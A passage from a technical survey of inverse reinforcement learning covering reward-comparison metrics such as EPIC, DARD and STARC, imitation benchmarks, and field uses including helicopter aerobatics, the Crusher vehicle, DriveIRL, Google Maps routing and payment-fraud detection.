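| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels to find failures | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, using only its own margins | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels was the best classifier but moved further from the original reward, although the paper's text states that its distance was the smallest. Patel and colleagues proved that the extra constraints leave fewer possible rewards, but the true one may not be among them. Requiring a large gap between the scores of two texts rules out the original reward if it scored them almost equally. The learned rewards were still useful for retraining. A model trained on a failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the original reward.

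These experiments provide little evidence about a model's goals. The researchers already knew that the training was about toxicity and chose the texts accordingly, so the methods did not have to identify an unknown goal. Both methods use only the trained model's output, not its internal workings. When Joselowitz and colleagues repeated their experiment with a small model whose safety training had failed, the recovered reward rated every test comment as harmless, even though the original reward penalized toxic text. IRL had captured the effect of the training on the model's output, not the reward used in training. A model that takes into account how its words will affect the reader and one that has merely become less likely to use certain words could produce the same pairs of texts, and so the same recovered reward.

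## How recovered rewards are tested

Saying that an IRL method works can mean any of four things. The model may predict behavior that it was not fitted to, as in the Pittsburgh taxi study. A policy trained on the recovered reward may do well in the setting of the demonstrations. Such a policy may do well in a changed setting, as when two of the ant's legs are disabled. Or the recovered reward may be close to the true one.

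A method can pass the prediction test and do well in the original setting, yet fail when the setting changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that can be adapted to the three routes. Suppose the driver's true rewards are −3.5 for A, −4.2 for B and −5.3 for C, and the driver never makes mistakes. A method recovers the right reward for A but swaps the other two. While A is open, the method predicts every trip correctly, and a program trained on its reward takes A, the best route. When roadworks close A, the driver switches to B, but the program switches to C, the worst route.

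The expected value difference (EVD) measures how much such a program loses. It is the policy loss that Brown and Niekum bounded, computed for the policy π̂ that is optimal for the learned reward:

EVD = V\*_R − V_R(π̂).

Both values are under the true reward R. In the example, the EVD is zero while A is open and 5.3 − 4.2 = 1.1 once it closes, so an EVD is meaningful only for the dynamics used to compute it. Computing an EVD also requires training a policy, which is slow, and a large EVD can mean either that the recovered reward is wrong or that the training failed. Nobody knows R for real drivers, so the taxi study could only test predictions.

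### Comparing two rewards directly

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between rewards that requires no policy training, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has three steps:

1. Remove shaping. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM, where m(s) is the average reward for leaving s with a random action to a random next state, and M is the average of m over all states. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s, it lowers m(s) equally, so the change cancels.
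2. Remove scale. Over a chosen set of moves, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Measure the correlation ρ between the two results, and convert it to a distance D = √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0 and opposite ones at distance 1.

Suppose a driver at one of two junctions, X and Y, can stay put or go to the other, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. One reward function gives 1 for every step that ends at Y, and the other gives 1 for every step that starts at Y.

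| Move | Pays for ending at Y | After step 1 | Pays for starting at Y | After step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.45 |
| X to Y | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Y to X | 0 | −0.50 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 |

For the reward for starting at Y, m(X) = 0, m(Y) = 1 and M = 0.5, so the reward for moving from X to Y becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The two original rewards have a correlation of zero, but after step 1 they are proportional, so the distance between them is zero. This is right because both make it best to go to Y and stay there. A reward of 1 for every change of junction really is different from these two, and its distance from each is 0.71.

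Gleave and colleagues proved that the EVD is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards. K is an upper limit on how many times more often the optimal policies for the two rewards make any given move than that move appears in the chosen set. The bound holds under any dynamics, including untested ones, but it is very loose. For the reward for ending at Y, with K = 4, the bound is about 450 times the distance D, although no policy can lose more than 10. It is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.022, which requires a correlation above 0.999.

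In practice, the distance predicted failures well. The group measured it in the maze Fu and colleagues had used for their moved-wall test, then trained new policies on each reward.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained along with the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Labels giving the true reward | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
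| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, with actions | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies adversarial IRL learned did well, but new policies trained on its rewards failed even in the original maze. Fu and colleagues had reported that the state-only version reached the goal after the wall moved, so that success was evidently fragile. The test puts IRL at a disadvantage, though, because the labels and comparisons contain more information about the reward than demonstrations do.

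The distance also depends on which moves the analyst compares. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except at a spot behind the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's moves, 0.02 on random moves and 0.40 on a mixture of the two. A policy trained on this reward scored −30.4.

### Taking the dynamics into account

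To compute m(s), EPIC pairs states at random, so some of the moves are impossible. For a home robot, they might include teleporting across the room. A learned reward can have any value on such moves because its training data contained nothing similar. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, a distance that draws the next states from a model of the dynamics instead. In a robot-arm test, EPIC put a reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than one learned from labels (0.182), although policies trained on them scored 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050. But DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, and it has no proven bound on policy loss. It is also sensitive to noise when all the moves available from a state have nearly equal rewards, as they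 often do in robotics with short time steps.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove shaping by fixing some policy π, such as acting at random, and replacing each reward with

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s),

averaged over next states. They then divide by a measure of the result's size and compute an ordinary distance. Because of the averaging, STARC also ignores differences that cancel out under the given dynamics. For example, swapping the rewards for a clear and a jammed ring road leaves the STARC distance at zero, which is correct as long as jams stay at 50%. To find out whether a reward will transfer, the analyst has to compute the distance under the new dynamics.

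STARC supports a stronger bound. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

U × (best true value − worst true value) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. This covers any two policies, so it still applies when training stops short of the optimum. There is a matching lower bound: a large distance guarantees that some such switch loses a lot. Skalse and colleagues showed that EPIC has neither property. Its bound grows with the size of the reward numbers, which shaping can inflate without putting any more value at stake.

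On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs, the correlation with the actual policy loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. These distances are harder to estimate in larger problems. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been zero. The estimated distance to the reward's exact opposite was 1.71, so the estimates ranked the two correctly despite being inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of data that contain few of the possible transitions.

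### What the benchmarks can show

All these distances require the true reward, so researchers can use them only where they know it. Grid worlds, including Objectworld, are convenient because the best policy is easy to compute exactly. But a program usually generates the demonstrations, and its mistakes often follow the same model that the IRL method assumes.

Most larger tests use MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the half-cheetah, ant and humanoid tasks. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) point out in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* that the goal in most of these tasks is to run forward, and that every episode starts in almost the same position. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred a goal that would carry over to a different setting.

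Episode length can also reveal the goal of a task. In several of the tasks a run ends when the body falls, so a learner that gets a positive reward at every step will try to stay upright whatever the demonstrations show. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) isolated this effect in *DERAIL* with a task where the learner can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when each step was worth +1 and did worse than random when each step was worth −1. A third implementation did the opposite.

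DERAIL is a set of small diagnostic tasks, each testing for one weakness. One task offers a safe path and a shortcut with a 50% chance of a penalty of 100, which catches methods that assume the expert controls chance outcomes. In another, the learner starts in a branch that the expert never entered, so the demonstrations don't show which way to turn.

MAGICAL tests transfer more broadly. A person demonstrates a task, such as pushing blocks into clusters by color, in one fixed arrangement. The learner is then tested on versions with new positions, colors, shapes, numbers of blocks or friction. Toyer and colleagues tested mainly behavioral cloning and GAIL, and found both brittle, especially when positions or colors changed a lot. Training on several tasks at once or on altered images sometimes helped with small changes but not with large ones. They also tried apprenticeship learning, which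 did poorly on most of the tasks even without any changes.

### Half a million agents

Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks, varying more than 50 design choices. How they rescaled the observations often affected performance much more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, often worked about as well as techniques designed for adversarial training.

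Trained programs gave the demonstrations for eight of the ten tasks, and people gave them for the other two, which were opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. AIRL's reward formula worked best with demonstrations by programs, and showing the discriminator the actions as well as the states usually helped. With demonstrations by people, GAIL's formula worked best and leaving out the actions helped. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's formula works better when an exact match is impossible. People pause to think, and they had decided for themselves when each task was finished, while the learner always had to run for 200 steps. Two tasks are too few to be conclusive, but most of the field's benchmark scores come from demonstrations by programs.

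The study measured how well the learned policies performed but did not check whether the recovered rewards were correct. AIRL's shaping term, for example, made little difference to policy performance, but Fu and colleagues had added it to help rewards transfer to new environments, which these experiments did not test.

The *imitation* library (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) provides tested versions of seven algorithms, so that new methods aren't compared against bad implementations of old ones. Its benchmarks use MuJoCo tasks with fixed episode lengths. AIRL nearly matched the expert on the half-cheetah (3,444 against 3,465) but scored −110 on the standard ant, where the expert scored 2,408 and random actions −356. Fu and colleagues had tested AIRL on a modified ant. Behavioral cloning, which infers no reward, reached at least 81% of the expert's score on all five tasks, so good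 results on them are not evidence that a method has recovered the reward.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still measure different things. The main results for trust region reward optimization are policy scores in the setting where the demonstrations took place. The QVIRL paper reports how often the true reward fell inside the predicted intervals. For loop-free IRL, Chen and colleagues measured success rates in mazes, completed subtasks in a simulated kitchen, and accuracy at telling good trajectories from bad ones on two other tasks. They also reported how well the recovered reward correlated with the true reward in value (Pearson) and in rank (Spearman).

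These figures can't be put on one scale, and the two correlations can disagree. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, a competing method called DIFO had a higher Pearson correlation than loop-free IRL (0.83 against 0.72) but a lower Spearman correlation (0.79 against 0.81). Neither correlation removes the effect of shaping. The two rewards in the junction example are equivalent, yet both correlations between them are zero. A low correlation may therefore mean only that a method's reward is shaped differently from the one the benchmark's designer chose. IQ-Learn's rewards matched the true ones far more closely in its own paper than in this comparison, and the figures don't show how much of that difference comes from the task, the implementation or the shaping.

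Comparisons between methods are more reliable within one paper, where the same group ran every method on the same data. The results still depend on how carefully that group tuned the competing methods.

### What data a reward needs in order to transfer

While the ring road jams half the time, a softmax driver's choices reveal only its average value, −5. If the analyst also sees choices made when jams are at 90%, and these put the road's value at −9, there are two equations:

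0.5c + 0.5j = −5 and 0.1c + 0.9j = −9.

The only solution is c = 0 for a clear road and j = −10 for a jam, and these values can predict the driver's choices however often jams occur. But if it never snowed during the recorded trips, the reward for driving in snow remains unknown.

The transfer guarantee that Villin and colleagues proved makes this precise. With N demonstrations from well-chosen dynamics, the loss under new dynamics P is, up to logarithmic factors, at most on the order of

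c/N + b(P).

The first term shrinks with more demonstrations. The second, b(P), measures how strongly behavior under P depends on parts of the reward that none of the demonstrated dynamics reveal, and only a different choice of dynamics can reduce it.

They tested this on random MDPs with 20 states. Each method received 100 demonstrations, from either one or all of ten available dynamics, and was then evaluated on 1,000 new dynamics. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the last column, some of the ten dynamics gave nearly the same information about the reward, while others were very different.

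| Method | Evenly varied dynamics | Unevenly varied dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing the most informative dynamics | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, using all ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, one setting | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioral cloning, one setting | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL, one setting | 26.6 | 96.1 |

With demonstrations from a single setting, the inferred reward transferred worse than a plain copy of the behavior. IRL did better only when the demonstrations came from several settings. The best version also skipped the initial cycle through all the dynamics, which the guarantee requires, so the theory's conditions are stricter than necessary.

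In a second test, with 100 random mazes, choosing the most informative maze each time worked as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The method often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good. These experiments used at most 49 states, and the simulated demonstrator made exactly the kind of random errors that the learner assumed.

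## Use outside the laboratory

Projects outside the laboratory measure how well a machine works, how often its choices match people's (as in the Pittsburgh taxi study), or how much engineering time the method saves. They can't measure how close a recovered reward is to the true one, because nobody knows the true reward of, for example, a driver on a public road.

### Helicopter aerobatics

An early attempt to use IRL on a real machine ended with people setting the reward weights by hand. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues wanted a radio-controlled helicopter about 1.4 meters long to perform flips, rolls and steep circles. The reward had 24 features, including squared deviations from the target flight path, squared control inputs and squared changes in those inputs. They ran Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm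 on a pilot's flight to find the weights, but the intermediate weights often produced controllers that were unsafe to fly. They then raised or lowered the weights themselves for the features on which the controller differed most from the pilot. After a few rounds of this, the helicopter completed four maneuvers that no autonomous helicopter had done before.

In the three-route example, the same algorithm's weights selected the slowest route at one step, which suggests what went wrong. A similar step could destroy a helicopter, whereas a driver would only lose a few minutes.

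The group's best-known flights used demonstrations in a different way. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, learned the intended flight path and the dynamics, and again chose the reward by hand:

1. The pilot flies for 20 minutes, which gives a crude model of the dynamics.
2. The pilot flies the maneuver about ten times, and the group keeps the best five or so. An expectation-maximization algorithm treats each flight as a noisy copy of one intended path, flown at a varying pace, and estimates that path.
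3. The group refits the dynamics around each moment t of the path, giving data from moment t′ a weight of exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²), with σ between one and two seconds. The crude model could be wrong by up to 3g of vertical acceleration.
4. A controller minimizes a hand-chosen penalty for leaving the path, replanning the next two seconds 20 times a second.

In the helicopter's first autonomous run of a full airshow, its typical position error was 3.29 meters. Data from its own flights reduced the error to 1.75 meters, and the pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations. For the tic-toc, a maneuver in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, a hand-written path had failed repeatedly, but the learned path worked on the first attempt. A fairly wide range of rewards also worked, probably because the learned path was already close to one the helicopter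 could fly. The demonstrations mainly supplied the path and the dynamics rather than the reward, although people often count these flights as a success of IRL.

### Crusher

Crusher, an experimental off-road vehicle funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, could cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Its planner looked for the path with the lowest total cost across a map of terrain costs. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) learned those costs with LEARCH, a successor to maximum margin planning that allows non-linear cost functions. Engineers still designed the terrain features and the planners.

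The first use was to turn satellite and aerial data into cost maps before a drive. In a timed test on two square kilometers, engineers needed 60 minutes to label terrain and tune costs, while drawing example paths took 12 minutes. The map learned from those paths also matched held-out paths better, with a loss of 0.43 against 0.56 for the engineers' map. In field runs on two courses of about 6 km, Crusher drove 2% to 3% further with the learned map but crossed easier ground, which lowered the total cost by 23% on one course and 15% on the other. The onboard perception system computed that cost with a function engineers had written, so the learned map was not scored on its own costs. Learned maps became the default in 2007 and 2008, and the vehicle drove more than 600 km with them in tests that its sponsor monitored.

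Silver and colleagues then replaced the onboard cost function as well. Engineers had worked on the old one for more than three years, making 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters. The new one required about 3 km of driving by remote control, which took operators a few hours in total. The group compared four versions over more than 150 km. The counts of safety stops below are calculated from published averages.

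| Onboard cost function | Speed (m/s) | Motor current (A) | Safety stops in 295 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 3.24 | 7.53 | 8 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 | 7.11 | 16 |
| Learned with the short-range planner | 3.28 | 7.35 | 10 |
| Same, with demonstrations adjusted to that planner | 3.39 | 7.02 | 9 |

The version with twice as many stops had learned its costs using the long-range planner, but the short-range planner chose Crusher's movements. The long-range planner ignores limits on how the vehicle can turn, so fairly low costs are enough to make it steer around a rock. The short-range planner considers only a few possible moves at a time and needs higher costs to do the same. A learned cost function can therefore be unsafe when a different planner uses it, even on the same vehicle and terrain.

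The best learned version was about as safe as the hand-built one and slightly faster. The bigger gain was in human effort.

### Planners for road cars

Self-driving cars posed the same tuning problem. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) used maximum entropy IRL to train a neural network cost function. On a year of recorded driving, it clearly beat the hand-designed function then running on their research vehicles. In *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) used a ranking-based form of IRL to tune the planner in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Their framework also collects and labels training data automatically. They report that the tuned planner performed well in simulation and on public roads.

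Later comparisons also favored learning over manual tuning. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) found that maximum entropy IRL outperformed an expert's manual tuning, measured by how much value the policy lost relative to the demonstrated one. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compares maximum entropy, maximum margin and manual tuning with the rest of the planner held fixed. Both learned versions were clearly more human-like than the manual one, and maximum entropy was only marginally ahead of maximum margin. For this task, learning from data therefore seems to matter much more than the choice of IRL method.

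The most detailed road test is by Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, at the self-driving company Motional. Their planner, DriveIRL, works in three stages:

1. Hand-written code proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. A hand-written safety filter removes any trajectory that could leave the car without a safe way to continue.
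3. A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the best one.

Only the scoring is learned, using the maximum entropy model. The candidates are few enough that their weights can be summed directly, so learning needs no inner planning loop.

The network has about 88,700 parameters and learned from 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas. Phan-Minh and colleagues mainly wanted the car to follow traffic well, so they left out scenes with lane changes. The network's inputs are hand-designed features, and some are critical. When they removed the feature for time to a possible collision, the collision measure in replayed scenes rose from 0.001 to 0.055. The other cars in a replay don't react, so these figures probably overstate the danger.

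The car then drove itself in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, handling sudden braking ahead and cars cutting in. In a test without the safety filter, it drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the people on board overrode it twice for undesired behavior. The trial was successful but far too short to establish how often such a planner would crash.

Some newer systems have no separate cost function to tune. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift toward networks that map sensor data directly to actions, although many robots still combine learned and hand-designed parts.

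### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used IRL to recommend routes worldwide. They trained on 110 million trips taken over two weeks by people using the app's navigation. The states are about 200 million road segments, the actions are turns, and the outcome of each turn is deterministic.

Barnes and colleagues learned a reward instead of a policy for practical reasons. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so with S road segments and A possible turns at each, a policy table has on the order of S²A entries, while a reward table has on the order of SA. They can also compute and store the reward for every turn in advance, then use a fast route-finding algorithm for each request. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every route, which is too slow for an online service.

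Even one training step on the whole road network would need too much memory, so the group split the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each, using only trips there. A reward trained in one region predicted routes less accurately in others, so drivers' preferences or the map data differ between regions.

They also compressed the road graph, which is stored as a table with a row for each segment and as many columns as the largest number of exits from any segment. One complicated junction therefore adds mostly empty columns to the whole table. They split such junctions into several simpler ones to remove those columns, and merged each segment that has only one exit with the segment after it, since there is no choice to model. In the test area, these changes cut the number of rows from 124,402 to 84,944 and the average number of columns from 4.9 to 3.0. Training ran 2.7 times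 as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy.

The remaining cost is planning. The group's new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), uses softmax choice only for the first H steps:

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route finder, to compute the reward of the best route from every segment to the destination.
2. Starting from those values, apply the soft Bellman equation H times.
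3. From each point on the demonstrated route, predict softmax choices for H steps and the best route after that.
4. Adjust the reward to bring the predictions closer to the demonstration, and repeat.

With H = 0 the algorithm is essentially maximum margin planning, with H = 1 it is the Bayesian IRL likelihood, and with unlimited H it is maximum entropy IRL. In the earlier example, three routes are equally good, and two of them share a road before splitting at the next junction. With H = 1, the shared road counts as one option and gets half of the trips. With H = 2, the algorithm accounts for the split, and the shared road gets two thirds. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, comparing many options nearby and approximating the rest.

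A finite horizon also avoids endless loops in maximum entropy IRL. The group proved that the training loss is finite if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponentiated rewards, excluding the destination, is below 1, and infinite if it is above 1. For the earlier junction with two loops that each have a reward of −0.5, this eigenvalue is 2e^(−0.5), or about 1.21, so the loss is infinite.

### How large the gain was

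The baselines were the fastest route, the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, and older IRL methods. The table shows how often the recommended route exactly matched the route taken in nine test cities. A linear reward is a weighted sum of road features. The large reward adds a neural network and a separate number for every connection between road segments. The worldwide version has 360 million parameters.

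| Method | Reward | Driving | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | – | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with penalties | Hand-tuned | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum entropy | Linear | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| RHIP | Linear | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Maximum margin planning | Large | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL | Large | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy | Large | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP | Large | 50.3% | 55.6% |

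The widely quoted improvement of 16% to 24% is the relative increase in exact matches over the hand-tuned penalties. For driving worldwide, matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters, which the group tested only in the nine cities, although the paper's abstract describes the whole range as global. Exact matching is strict, since one different turn counts as a miss. The average overlap between recommended and actual routes worldwide rose only from 69.1% to 72.1%.

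RHIP beat the next-best method's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points in each column, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122, so its real advantage is speed. The large reward improved accuracy much more. It could correct errors in the map, such as a road in Nottingham marked as private because of a gate that is never closed. Each such correction applies to only one road, so this part of the reward is of no use where a new road opens. The trips also came from people with navigation switched on, so some of these people were probably following the app's suggestions rather than their own preferences.

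Several ideas for speeding up training failed. A more sophisticated eigenvalue solver was numerically unstable, and solving the equations directly helped only on graphs of up to about 10,000 segments. A storage format that leaves out empty entries was 50 times slower. The group also rejected re-ranking the five or so routes that Google Maps already offered, because people often took a route that was not among them.

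Barnes and colleagues write that they applied the method in Google Maps, and their design uses the learned rewards to answer live requests. But all their measurements are comparisons with recorded trips, and they report no trial of whether people given the new routes arrived sooner or were happier with them.

### Explaining fraud and medical decisions

In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), He, Han and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to fraudulent payment sequences at the payment company Ant International, then generated artificial sequences to train its fraud detectors. An action is the next payment attempt, with its card, device, amount and waiting time. The reward is a weighted sum of hand-made features, including combinations such as "the last payment was rejected" and "now using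 a different card on the same device". They set the weights by feature matching, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. A fixed model based on the company's risk system simulates whether each payment succeeds.

He and colleagues measured the share of all fraud that appeared among the 2% of payments rated riskiest. For the main detector, the artificial sequences raised this share by 1.6 percentage points. Repeating real fraud cases raised it by 1.1 points, and sequences from a behavioral clone with the same policy network and choices lowered it by 0.4. For a detector based on decision trees, repeating real cases worked better, and for another detector, every kind of added data reduced the share.

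In a 30-day test on part of the company's live payments, the share rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. The detectors caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment. The method now runs in the company's production system.

He and colleagues checked the reward itself less thoroughly. In one real case, the learned reward was high for quickly retrying a rejected payment at the same amount, often with a different card. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of fraudulent sequences and 0.25% of legitimate ones, so it helps investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't establish what the fraudsters want. They presumably retry because they want the money. If the company changed how it handles rejected payments, they might stop, but the learned reward for retrying would still be high.

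Chan and van der Schaar's intensive-care study has a similar gap. Its reward for ventilation makes medical sense, but medical plausibility is a weaker check than asking the people who made the decisions, as Rust did with Harold Zurcher.

### Conditions for success

In the systems that worked, planning was already easy. Google Maps and Crusher had fast route planners, while DriveIRL and the fraud system chose from short lists of candidates. Osa and colleagues noted in 2018 that IRL methods that require a model of the dynamics had mostly been applied to problems where the dynamics were completely known, such as driving simulators. Of these cases, the helicopter had the dynamics that were hardest to model, and the group working on it gave up on inferring the reward.

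People also did much of the work in advance. Google's training started from existing hand-tuned penalties, and both DriveIRL and the fraud system used hand-made features. The training data ranged from 3 km of driving for Crusher to 110 million trips for Google, so a large dataset is not always necessary. Crusher needed so little because each path implied that the driver had rejected many nearby alternatives.

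Mistakes also did little harm, or a safeguard limited the damage. A poor route wastes a few minutes, and a missed fraud costs about $25. Crusher had a safety operator, and DriveIRL normally ran with its filter.

Few of these projects compared IRL with cloning, so it's harder to say when cloning would have done just as well. The fraud study did compare them, and the sequences from IRL were more useful than the clone's for all four detectors, on every measure. In driving, though, IRL is not the only method that has worked. Phan-Minh and colleagues cite a 2021 system that drove in San Francisco with a planner trained by imitation and a hand-written fallback. Published cases also overrepresent successes. The 2006 helicopter paper mentions the unsafe weights in a single sentence, and a company that tried IRL and went back to tuning by hand would have little reason to publish.
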